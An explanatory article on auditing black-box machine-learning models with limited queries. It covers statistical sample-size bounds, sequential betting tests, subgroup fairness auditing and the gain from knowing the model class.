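# Auditing black-box models with a limited number of queries: sample sizes, active query selection and model capacity

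## Auditing a model through its answers alone

In a black-box audit, the auditor can send inputs to a machine-learning model and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. To audit a lending model, for example, the auditor submits loan applications and records which ones the model approves. Each application is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the auditor may send. How much the auditor can establish within a given budget depends partly on whether they draw queries at random or use earlier answers to choose each one, and partly on how flexible the model might be.

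### Who audits, and why queries are scarce

External auditors usually have to work from a model's answers alone. They rarely have access to its parameters, training data or internal documentation, according to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), which uses a credit-approval system as its main example. Some of these auditors work for the state. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, has an agreement with PEReN, a government service of technical specialists, that includes help with algorithm auditing. Campaign groups also test models from outside. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), Privacy International set up job listings on two recruitment platforms and applied to them with test CVs.

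Most outsiders have to rely on queries because records of a company's past decisions are hard to get. Companies share such records mostly on their own terms, according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), and the duty to protect the people in them limits access further. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) did obtain records of 4 million job applications to 156 employers for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, but they describe themselves as the only group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms independently at scale.

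Queries take time and money. An auditor often reaches a model only through an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), and *CAFÉ* (2025), a paper on testing whether models have forgotten data, notes that providers commonly cap the rate of calls or charge for each one. Data protection also limits queries. A realistic query to a lending model contains somebody's financial history, and the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires whoever handles personal data to use no more of it than the purpose requires. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) lists this duty among the obstacles to large audits, and points out that providers keep updating their systems, so the auditor has to pay for the whole audit again. Sometimes the auditor and the platform negotiate the limit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le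 Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that they agree on a budget before the audit starts.

A regulator with legal powers can loosen some of these limits. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text) allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and to request access through an API. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that the Commission may set a minimum throughput for that access, and that the provider must remove constraints that materially impede the evaluation. These powers cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. They don't help a researcher who wants to test a bank's credit model, and even a regulator with unlimited throughput has limited staff and many companies to examine.

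### What the audit measures

The number that the audit is to find is the audited property, written μ. It might be a failure rate, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses. Most of the theory uses the demographic parity gap, which is the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. For a model h and two groups of applicants, labelled 1 and 0,

μ(h) = P(h approves x, given x in group 1) − P(h approves x, given x in group 0).

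If the model approves 60% of the applicants in group 1 and 45% of those in group 0, the gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points. To compute it, the auditor needs the model's decisions and each applicant's group, but doesn't need to know who would have repaid. This makes the measure convenient but crude. Pitsiorlas and colleagues study it alongside the equal-opportunity gap, which compares approval rates only among applicants who truly merit approval. The equal-opportunity gap requires known outcomes and leaves the auditor with fewer usable cases. Zaccour and colleagues describe measures of this family as a starting point for noticing disparities, which then need interpretation.

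Any such gap also depends on which population of applicants is measured. Bommasani and colleagues found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on them by the standards of US employment law. An earlier study had pooled all of a vendor's data and found very little adverse impact. An auditor can therefore estimate the pooled gap precisely and still miss the disparity that matters, and extra queries cannot correct for choosing the wrong population.

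The theory usually assumes that the auditor has plenty of realistic applications and knows the group of each one, so that only the model's answers are scarce. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which began the line of work on choosing audit queries adaptively, makes this assumption. Zaccour and colleagues remark that it suits public benchmark data better than real audits, where the auditor often cannot get the sensitive attribute.

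Since the auditor sees only some of the model's answers, the result is an estimate. The tolerance, ε, is how far the estimate may be from the truth, and the failure probability, δ, is the highest allowed probability that the error exceeds ε. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the estimated gap differs from the true gap by more than 2 percentage points in at most one audit out of twenty, on average.

### Model classes and their capacity

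An auditor who cannot see the model may still know what type it is. The bank might disclose that it uses a linear rule, which adds up weighted features of the application and approves if the total passes a cut-off. The set of models to which the audited one is assumed to belong is the model class, H. Knowing H is useful because it lets one answer carry information about others: if the rule is a cut-off on income alone, and the model approves an applicant who earns 30,000, the auditor need not ask about one who earns 40,000. How far this kind of inference goes depends on the capacity of the class, meaning how many different labellings of a set of inputs its members can produce. (A labelling is one assignment of "approve" or "refuse" to every input in the set.)

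The classical measure of capacity is based on shattering. A class of models shatters a set of inputs if it contains a model for every possible labelling of them. For example, a linear rule on two features, such as income and debt, treats each applicant as a point in the plane and approves those on one side of a straight line. Three points that form a triangle have eight possible labellings. A line can put all three points on the same side or separate any one of them from the other two. Either side can be the approved one, so these four splits produce all eight labellings, and linear rules shatter the three points.

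With four points the lines fail, wherever the points lie. Suppose first that one of them is inside the triangle of the other three. Approve the inner point and refuse the corners: a half-plane that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle, so no line leaves the inner point alone on its side. Suppose instead that the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Approve one pair of opposite corners and refuse the other pair. The diagonals cross, and the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line at once. (If three of the points are on one line, it is enough to label the middle one differently from its neighbours.)

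The VC dimension, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter. For linear rules on k features, d = k + 1. Only one set of that size has to be shattered, so d = 3 for lines in the plane even though they cannot shatter three points on a straight line. A class that shatters d inputs must contain at least 2^d models, one for each labelling, but a large class can still have a small VC dimension. There are infinitely many possible income cut-offs, but they shatter at most one applicant, because no cut-off refuses the richer of two applicants and approves the poorer.

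For the models that companies actually deploy, the VC dimension is hard to work out. Godinot and colleagues therefore measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which one can estimate by experiment. Take m inputs x₁, …, xₘ and toss a fair coin for each, with result σᵢ = +1 or −1. Code the model's answers in the same way, +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Then look for the model in the class whose answers match the coins best, and average its score over many rounds of tossing:

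R(H) = (1/m) · E[ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ)) ].

The sum inside is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. If the class holds a single model, that model matches half the coins on average, and R = 0. If the class can fit every labelling, some member matches all m coins each time, and R = 1. For a class of two models, one that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody, the best sum is the absolute difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Averaging this over the coin tosses and dividing by m gives R = 0.375 for four inputs and about 0.08 for a hundred. R falls as the sample grows unless the class is rich enough to fit the coin tosses equally well in larger samples.

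Many modern model classes have high capacity. Over-parameterised neural networks, which have more adjustable weights than the training data can determine, can memorise arbitrary labellings, and Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) base their analysis of audits in *Fairness Auditing* on this. Capacity depends on the data as well as the class. Godinot and colleagues measured it for four types of model on three tables of data about people. Decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it) reached the maximum of 1 on a table of 395 students and on one of 22,268 adults with their incomes. On the third table, 6,172 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data, no class scored above 0.2. Repeated records are a possible cause, since a model must give identical records the same answer.

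In this literature, a model class has "large capacity" if it can fit random labels on as many inputs as the audit is likely to cover. Large capacity is not a sign of a bad model. Godinot and colleagues note that large models can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new cases, so a company has no commercial reason to avoid them. An auditor also cannot infer from the capacity of a class how the one model in use behaves, because a large network may implement a very simple rule.

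### What a set of answers leaves open

After each query, the auditor can rule out every model in the class that would have answered differently. The remaining models form the version space. The μ-diameter is the largest difference in the audited property, μ, between any two of them. It measures how uncertain the auditor still is about μ. This uncertainty can be very small even when the version space holds thousands of models, provided that they all have nearly the same value of μ.

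An example with four applicants illustrates both. They earn 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand. The first and third belong to group 0, and the second and fourth to group 1. The table compares two auditors who send the same two queries. They ask first about the applicant earning 30 thousand, whom the model refuses, and then about the one earning 40 thousand, whom it approves. One auditor knows only that the model is some function of the application, so all 16 labellings are possible. The other knows that the model applies an income cut-off, which leaves five possibilities (it approves nobody, the richest one, two or three, or everybody).

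| Answers so far | Any labelling: models left | Range of the gap | μ-diameter | Income cut-off: models left | Range of the gap | μ-diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 to ½ | ½ |
| 30 refused | 8 | −1 to ½ | 1½ | 3 | 0 to ½ | ½ |
| 30 refused, 40 approved | 4 | −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second auditor needs only two answers, because they determine the other two. The first auditor learns about only two applicants from the same number of answers. Godinot and colleagues conclude that when the company discloses nothing, an auditor who doesn't know the class is in effect assuming the class of all labellings.

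Ruling out models in this way works only if the audited model always gives the same answer to the same input, and not all deployed systems do. Privacy International submitted identical CVs for identical jobs and received different scores on both platforms. On one, Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Random sampling can still estimate the average behaviour of such a system, but a single answer can't rule out a model for certain.

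### Two guarantees

Yan and Zhang distinguish two guarantees that an auditor might give. In the first, direct estimation, the auditor guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the property's value for the model as it answered during the audit, except with probability δ. This is the usual guarantee in a survey, and it doesn't cover what the company does after the audit.

After an audit, a company can change its model considerably without contradicting any answer it gave. Verma and colleagues give an example with two groups of six people. The audited model approves four people in one group and two in the other, a gap of 1/3. The company then changes its decision on one unqueried person in each group, so the model approves five and one, and the gap doubles to 2/3. Every answer the auditor holds is still correct, so resending the old queries would not reveal the change. Yan and Zhang cite the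 Volkswagen emissions scandal as evidence that companies do game tests when the penalties are high.

Their second promise, manipulation-proof estimation, covers this. The estimate must be within ε of μ(h) for every model h in the version space, that is, for every model in the class that gives the same answers to the audit queries. The company may then switch to any of these without making the auditor's figure wrong by more than ε. An auditor can meet the condition exactly when the μ-diameter is at most 2ε, by reporting the midpoint of the remaining range. (Godinot and colleagues ask for a diameter below ε instead, a stricter convention that changes the constants and little else.)

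Yan and Zhang show by example that a good procedure for the first promise may need many more queries to deliver the second as well. Let group 0 consist of a single applicant whom every model in the class refuses. Let group 1 consist of n applicants, and let the class contain every labelling of them, so that its VC dimension is n. The approval rate in group 0 is zero, so the gap is the share of group 1 that the model approves. The auditor wants to estimate this gap to within ε = 1/4.

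For direct estimation, a fixed number of random queries to group 1 is enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, 24 queries keep the error within 1/4 with probability at least 0.9. This number does not depend on n. It is the same whether the class holds 2^1,000 models or 2^1,000,000, because random sampling estimates one average of one model, regardless of the other models in the class.

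The manipulation-proof promise requires a μ-diameter of at most 2ε = 1/2. Suppose the auditor has asked about q of the n applicants in group 1 and the model has refused them all. The version space still contains the model that refuses everyone, with a gap of 0, and the model that approves every applicant the auditor did not ask about, with a gap of (n − q)/n. The μ-diameter is therefore 1 − q/n, and bringing it down to 1/2 takes n/2 queries. With 10,000 applicants in the group, the auditor must ask about 5,000. Choosing them carefully does not help, because each answer reveals the model's decision on only one applicant.

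The figure of 5,000 comes from the class, not from the size of the group. If the auditor knew that the lender applied an income cut-off to the same 10,000 people, one query would be enough, about the applicant in the middle of the income ranking. If the model approves that applicant, it approves at least half the group, and if it refuses, it approves less than half. Either way, the remaining range is at most 1/2 wide.

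## Setting a query budget with random sampling

The simplest audit draws applicants at random from each group, submits their applications and compares the approval rates. The number of queries needed depends on the tolerance and the failure probability but not on the kind of model, so an auditor can set the budget before knowing anything about the model. A method that chooses its queries adaptively is worth using only if it needs fewer queries than random sampling.

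### A budget that holds for any model

Suppose the auditor draws n applicants from each group, independently of one another, and subtracts one observed approval rate from the other. Hoeffding's inequality covers this difference as well as a single rate. It applies to any sum of independent quantities that each lie in a fixed interval, and the bound depends on the squares of the interval lengths. Here there are 2n answers, and turning one refusal into an approval moves the estimated gap by 1/n. The squares add up to 2n · (1/n²) = 2/n, so

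P(|estimated gap − true gap| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε² ÷ (2/n)) = 2 · exp(−nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε² queries per group.

With δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.69. A tolerance of 5 percentage points then requires 1,476 queries per group, and a tolerance of 2 points requires about 9,222. Yan and Zhang use this procedure as their baseline and say it needs "of order 1/ε²" queries. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of queries, whereas cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 roughly doubles it. Bounding the difference in one step takes fewer queries than estimating each group's rate to within ε/2 and splitting the failure probability between the two estimates, which would require about 3,506 queries per group for the 5-point tolerance.

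Hoeffding's inequality holds for every pair of approval rates and every sample size, so it requires more queries than an approximation that holds only for large samples. In large samples, the estimated gap closely follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. One answer has variance p(1 − p), where p is the group's approval rate, and this is at most 1/4. With n queries per group, the estimated gap therefore has variance at most 1/(2n). Using this maximum and setting 1.96 · √(1/(2n)) equal to ε gives n = 1.92/ε².

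| Tolerance ε | Hoeffding, queries per group | Normal approximation, worst case, queries per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 369 | 192 |
| 0.05 | 1,476 | 768 |
| 0.02 | 9,222 | 4,802 |
| 0.01 | 36,889 | 19,207 |

Figures from the normal approximation are reliable when each group's sample contains a fair number of both approvals and refusals (ten of each is a common rule of thumb). They fail when one of the answers is rare. If a lender approves 0.5% of a group and the auditor sends 100 applications from it, there is a 61% chance that all 100 are refused. The estimated variance for that group is then zero, so the group adds nothing to the stated margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid in such cases but requires more queries than necessary, and rare failures need separate bounds.

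Neither column depends on the capacity of the model class, so auditing a neural network takes the same 1,476 queries per group as auditing a linear rule. The argument assumes that the model doesn't change while the auditor samples, and it applies only to direct estimation.

An audit by random sampling also needs applicants from the right population. According to a theorem in *P2NIA* (2025), an auditor who samples from a population at distance α from the true one can be wrong about the gap by α. Distance here is the largest difference between an event's probabilities in the two populations. Suppose that a model approves applicants only if they belong to group 1 and have a certain feature, that no real applicant has this feature, and that 5% of the auditor's invented applicants do. The true gap is zero because the model approves no real applicants, but the auditor measures a gap of 5 percentage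 points.

### What raises the cost, and what lowers it

A small group needs no more queries than a large one if the auditor knows everyone's group beforehand and can draw from each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. An auditor who can only draw from the whole population needs about 21,000 draws to get 1,476 members of a group that makes up 7% of applicants. The data may also contain too few records from the small group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses US census data in which 2,562 of 38,869 people are Black or African American. Even if an auditor queried every record, Hoeffding's inequality would only bound the error in the estimated gap for the wider population at 2.8 percentage points.

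Stratified sampling can lower the cost too. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants in the upper half of the income range and 10% in the lower half. The overall rate is 50%, so a single random answer has the maximum variance of 0.25. If the auditor draws exactly half the sample from each income band, chance no longer decides how many high earners are in it, and only the variance within the bands, 0.09, remains. If both groups follow this pattern, the normal budget for a 5-point tolerance falls from 768 to about 277 queries per group. Strata in proportion to their share of the population never increase the variance, however badly the auditor chooses the bands. (Unequal allocation between strata can save more and is the subject of a later section.)

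Some properties take more queries to estimate than an approval rate. Many commercial models return a score instead of a decision, and auditors often compare groups by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case (say, a hateful comment) above a randomly chosen negative one (a harmless comment). The estimate is an average over pairs of comments, which are not independent because each comment appears in many pairs. Hoeffding's inequality still works if the auditor replaces the number of queries with the number of cases of the rarer label. Estimating the difference in ROC-AUC between two groups to within 5 points then takes 1,476 hateful and 1,476 harmless comments per group, or 5,904 queries in all, twice the budget for the parity gap. If the auditor can't pick comments by label and 10% are hateful, the number rises to about 14,760 comments per group.

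Hartmann and colleagues measured how many queries passive sampling needs to estimate this property. On a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, stratified sampling needed 452 queries to bring its average error over 20 runs below 0.05, and 5,956 to bring it below 0.02. On biographies that a commercial language model had sorted by profession, it needed 212 and 1,748. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Hoeffding budgets, because an average error below ε is a weaker requirement than an error below ε in 95% of audits. They also varied widely, and the 95% interval for the 5,956 figure ran from 1,268 to 7,652.

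Some models answer the same input differently each time, like the recruitment platforms that gave identical CVs different scores. Estimating a group average for such a model takes no extra queries, provided that each query uses a fresh applicant. Each answer is still 0 or 1, and the auditor can treat the applicant and the model's internal randomness as a single random draw. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) sets up its theory this way, with a joint distribution over inputs and outputs. Sending the same applicant twice is a poor use of the budget, because the second answer adds no information about how applicants differ.

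A claim about a particular application takes more queries to test when the model is randomised. If a deterministic model makes different decisions on two CVs that differ only in the name, the name must have affected the decision. With a randomised model, the auditor has to estimate two probabilities, which takes 1,476 submissions of each CV for a 5-point tolerance.

### Budgets for detecting a gap

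Often the auditor doesn't need a precise figure and only wants to know whether the gap exceeds what the rules permit. Singh and colleagues calculate budgets for this question. The auditor fixes a permitted gap Δ₀, which may be zero, and a false-alarm rate α, the probability of accusing a model that complies. The auditor also fixes the power, the probability of catching a violation of a presumed size Δ. With σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of a single answer in the two groups, the total number of queries is

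n = [ (z₁ + z₂)(σ₁ + σ₂) / (Δ − Δ₀) ]²,

where z₁ = 1.96 for α = 0.05 and z₂ = 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula assumes that the auditor divides the queries between the groups in proportion to σ₁ and σ₂.

In the paper's census example, a model predicts a high income for 34.8% of Black people and 44.0% of white people. With variances of 0.227 and 0.246 and a gap of about 9.3 percentage points, the formula gives 855 queries for both groups together. The calculation uses the two-sided critical value, 1.96, although the test is for a gap in one direction only. The one-sided value, 1.645, would reduce the budget to about 674 queries.

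Other comparisons between the groups cost more:

| Rate on which the groups differ | Presumed gap | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| predicted high income, among everybody | 0.09 | 855 |
| predicted high income, among those who have one | 0.11 | 1,379 |
| predicted low income, among those who have one | 0.03 | 6,540 |
| truly high income, among those predicted high | 0.06 | 4,364 |
| truly low income, among those predicted low | 0.003 | 846,671 |

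The second row needs 1.6 times as many queries as the first, even though its gap is larger, because only people with a high income count towards it. The last figure is more than twenty times the number of people in the data, mostly because the gap is only 0.3 points.

With 855 queries, the estimate still has a margin of about 6.5 points either way, so the auditor can say that the gap is probably not zero but can't say much about its size. Hoeffding's inequality coincidentally requires almost the same total, about 853 queries, for a tolerance of 9.3 points. With that many queries, an auditor who reported a gap only when the Hoeffding interval excluded zero would catch this violation about half the time, because the estimate is about as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

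The weakness of power-based budgets is that the auditor must assume the size of the gap in advance. If the permitted gap is zero and the true gap is half the assumed one, the audit needs four times as many queries as planned. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the missing figures from earlier audits or a small pilot study, but warn that adapting the main study to the pilot can bias the result.

Low approval rates also make audits harder. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. When few people are selected, a model can break this rule with a small parity gap, although Yan and Zhang suggest that a small gap may be thought of as a stronger version of the rule. For example, an employer who selects 2% of one group and 1.5% of another breaks the rule with a gap of half a percentage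 point. Detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 21,500 queries.

### Tests that may stop early

An auditor who sees a large disparity after 200 answers will want to stop. In an ordinary test, deciding when to stop based on the results so far raises the false positive rate, because each extra look at the data is another chance for random variation to cross the significance threshold. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

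Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the two approval rates are equal:

1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and picks a false-alarm rate α, say 0.05.
2. Before each round, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½, using only the answers from earlier rounds.
3. The auditor draws one applicant from each group and submits both. Y₁ and Y₀ are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.
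4. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀).
5. If the wealth reaches 1/α = 20, the auditor stops and reports a gap. Otherwise the next round begins.

With a stake of 0.3, the wealth grows by 30% when the model approves the applicant from group 1 and refuses the other. It shrinks by 30% in the reverse case and stays the same when both get the same answer. If the approval rates are equal, the wealth doesn't grow on average, whatever the betting strategy. By Ville's inequality (1939), wealth that starts at 1, never turns negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. The auditor may therefore check after every round without pushing the chance of a false alarm above that limit.

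If there is a gap, a good stake makes the wealth grow exponentially. For approval rates of 60% and 45%, the best fixed stake is about 0.29, and the wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 134 rounds, or 268 queries. The auditor doesn't know this stake at the start, so Chugg and colleagues begin at zero and adjust the stake with the Online Newton Step, a standard learning rule that moves it towards the side that has been winning. This takes somewhat longer than betting with the ideal stake, but the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap beforehand. The expected number of rounds is at most of order (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ²)), where Δ is the true gap, so the audit ends quickly when the gap is large. This bound also doesn't depend on the model's capacity.

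If the budget runs out before the test finds a gap, the auditor can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and report a gap if the wealth is at least U/α. With α = 0.05, a final wealth of 10 gives a 50% chance of reporting a gap. The error rate stays at α, although a regulator might struggle to defend a verdict that depended on a random draw.

To test against a permitted gap Δ₀, the auditor splits the wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts Δ₀ from the difference in each round. The auditor stops when the wealth in either game reaches 2/α = 40 times its starting value. The range of stakes that Chugg and colleagues give for this version includes negative ones, which the auditor has to exclude because they would make the wealth grow when the gap was well below the limit, and the test would flag compliant models. The expected number of queries now depends on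 1/(Δ − Δ₀)², so a model just over the limit can exhaust any realistic budget.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating the permutation test after every batch without a correction sometimes gave false-alarm rates above one half. Lowering the permitted error with each batch fixed this but delayed detection. Betting almost always detected gaps faster at a given false-alarm rate.

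A betting test can provide evidence that a model is unfair but not that it is fair, because low wealth may only mean that the auditor hasn't made enough queries. If the auditor stops when wealth is high, the gap observed at that point tends to overstate the true gap, so reporting its size requires a separate calculation.

The test of Pitsiorlas and colleagues can also clear a model. It compares how well the answers fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap below it, and stops when the ratio is high or low enough or after 4,000 queries. For models with parity gaps of about 17 points, it needed 191 to 215 queries on average, and every run reached the right verdict. For gaps of about 9 points, it averaged around 2,400 queries, and 25% to 30% of runs ended without a verdict. For equal-opportunity gaps of about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs ended without one. A fixed sample of up to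 4,000 queries gave the right verdict in at least 95% of runs in all these cases, so the test saved queries partly by leaving some audits inconclusive. Its stopping thresholds are also rules of thumb borrowed from a simpler test, and they don't guarantee an error rate.

Later work applies betting to measures other than approval rates. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024), the auditor sends the same stream of prompts to two versions of a language model, scores the responses, and bets that the scores differ. Zhou and colleagues test the hypothesis that a model performs acceptably in every subgroup above a minimum size, and let the auditor pick a new subgroup before every query based on everything seen so far.

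Suppose a model is acceptable if it is 90% correct, and the auditor bets that it is only 70% correct. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. In a subgroup where the model is right 70% of the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 queries. Zhou and colleagues also report conclusive results with as few as 20 observations in some experiments. With this freedom, however, the answers no longer represent any population, so the auditor can't use them to estimate an average or a gap.

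### One set of answers for many groups

Comparing only two groups is rarely enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that approves exactly the Black men and the white women in a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split. The model approves half of each gender and half of each race, but refuses every Black woman. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects this pattern with *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a case that five Black women brought against the company's seniority system. The court did not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

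When an auditor estimates k rates, each has its own chance of being wrong. The union bound deals with this by giving each group a failure probability of δ/k. Every one of the k rates is then within ε, with probability 1 − δ, if each group's sample has at least

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

members. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 738 for one group, about 1,198 for ten and 2,119 for a thousand. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, but if the groups don't overlap, the auditor has to pay for each one separately, and ten groups take about 12,000 queries in total.

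Betting tests have the same problem. The simplest remedy is to run one game per group and stop when the wealth in any game reaches k/α, where k is the number of groups. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study two alternatives. The first averages the wealth across games and stops when the average reaches 1/α. It never stops later than the simplest remedy, because the average is at least the largest wealth divided by k. The second multiplies the wealths, which works well when many groups are affected but badly when only one is, because the losing games shrink the product.

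Ignoring the size of the gaps, a balanced version needs about ln(k/α) rounds if few groups are affected and about (1/k) · ln(1/α) if many are. Each round takes an answer from every group, so the total number of queries hardly grows with k when many groups are affected. But the product requires the games to be independent, and they aren't if the auditor reuses the same answers from one reference group in every comparison.

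Groups that overlap can share answers: a query about a Black woman under thirty counts for every group she belongs to. Kearns and colleagues measure the unfairness towards a group g as its share of the population times the deviation of its approval rate,

P(g) · |P(approve | g) − P(approve)|.

If the auditor knows the groups' shares from unlabelled applications, a single random sample of ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) people is enough to estimate this quantity for all k groups at once. For the roughly one million groups defined by twenty yes-or-no attributes, with ε = δ = 0.05, the auditor needs to sample about 3,510 people, less than five times the number for one group.

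This takes so few queries because the measure weights each group by its share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the measure can't exceed 0.01, so an estimate with a tolerance of 0.05 gives no information about it. To estimate such a group's approval rate within 5 points, and keep the guarantee for all million groups, the auditor would need about 351,000 random queries.

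Some families of groups are infinite, such as all groups that a linear rule on age, income and other attributes can define. Counting them is then useless, but their capacity still limits the number of queries. Let G be the family of groups, and treat membership of a group as a labelling of applicants: +1 for members, −1 for everyone else. G then has a VC dimension and a Rademacher complexity, just as a model class does. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated share of people who are in the group and approved is within

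R(G) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the truth for every group in G at once, where m is the number of queries and R(G) is the Rademacher complexity averaged over random samples. The second term is the ordinary Hoeffding error for a single share. The first is the price of looking at all the groups.

The VC dimension of G, written d_G, gives an upper bound on R(G): R(G) ≤ √(2 · d_G · ln(em/d_G) / m), where e ≈ 2.718. For linear rules on 18 attributes, d_G = 19, and the two formulas together give a worst-case budget of about 176,000 queries at ε = δ = 0.05. An auditor with plenty of unlabelled applications can estimate R(G) directly before making any queries, and may find that it is much smaller than this bound.

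The capacity in these formulas is that of the groups, not of the audited model. The corresponding theorem in Kearns and colleagues adds the VC dimension of the model class to that of the groups, but only because they also want to train fair models, which requires a bound that holds for every model in the class. For a single model that was fixed before the auditor drew the sample, the bound doesn't need the VC dimension of the model class.

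A family of groups can also be too rich. If G contains every possible set of people, R(G) = 1 and the bound is useless. Requiring fairness across all these groups makes no sense either, because the people a model refused would count as a group with an approval rate of zero.

### Finding the worst-treated group

After collecting the model's answers, the auditor still has to search them for the group with the largest deviation. This search takes computing time but no more queries. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a problem known to be hard. The task in weak agnostic learning is to find a rule that predicts given labels better than guessing, without assuming that any rule in the class fits them perfectly.

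The link is easiest to see when the model approves half of all people. If the unfairness towards some group is γ, then membership of that group (or of its complement) predicts the model's decisions with accuracy ½ + 2γ. In the gerrymandering example, Black women make up a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so γ = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The rule "refused if a Black woman, otherwise approved" is right for three quarters of the population, which equals ½ + 2γ. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group that the model treats differently.

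Kearns and colleagues infer from this equivalence that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem for every population in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), even when groups are defined by simple combinations of attributes or linear rules. But ordinary machine learning often succeeds on problems that are hard in the worst case, and an auditor can train any classifier to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues did this with fast regression methods on crime data from US communities, using groups defined by linear rules on 18 attributes.

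Hsu and colleagues show that finding unfairly treated groups defined by linear rules remains computationally hard even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution. If the "learning with errors" problem is hard, as much modern cryptography assumes, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to find a group with even a small fixed fraction of the greatest unfairness. Deciding whether an unfair group exists is also hard under that assumption. They also give an efficient algorithm for a narrower family, the linear rules whose boundary passes through the mean of the attributes and so splits the population in half.

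*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) has since extended the hardness results to this narrower family. This is compatible with the algorithm running in polynomial time for any fixed tolerance, because the hardness results concern tolerances that shrink as the number of attributes grows. An auditor with three or four yes-or-no attributes faces neither problem, since a computer can check every combination.

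For larger families, a failed search doesn't prove that the model is fair, because a better algorithm might have found a group that the model treats unfairly. If the search does find a suspect group, the auditor can easily check it by drawing a fresh random sample from that group and another from everyone else, then comparing the approval rates. Because the group is fixed before these samples are drawn, the number of queries needed no longer depends on the capacity of the family, and 1,476 queries for each sample are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points.

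## Choosing queries when the type of model is known

Suppose a lender scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and approves those who score at least t. The auditor knows that the lender works this way but doesn't know t. In group 0 the scores follow a uniform distribution. In group 1 high scores are more common, and the density at score x is 2x. The lender then approves a share 1 − t of group 0 and a share 1 − t² of group 1, so the gap is

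μ = (1 − t²) − (1 − t) = t − t².

Since the gap depends only on t, the auditor can search for t instead of averaging random answers. The auditor first queries an applicant who scores 0.5. If the lender approves the applicant, t is at most 0.5; otherwise t is higher. Each further query at the midpoint halves the remaining interval, so after six queries its length is 1/64, or about 0.016. The gap changes by no more than t does, so the μ-diameter is also at most 0.016, and the midpoint of the remaining range of gaps is within 0.01 of the true gap. Random sampling with Hoeffding's inequality takes 36,889 queries per group for the same tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the search takes 13 queries and random sampling takes about 369 million per group.

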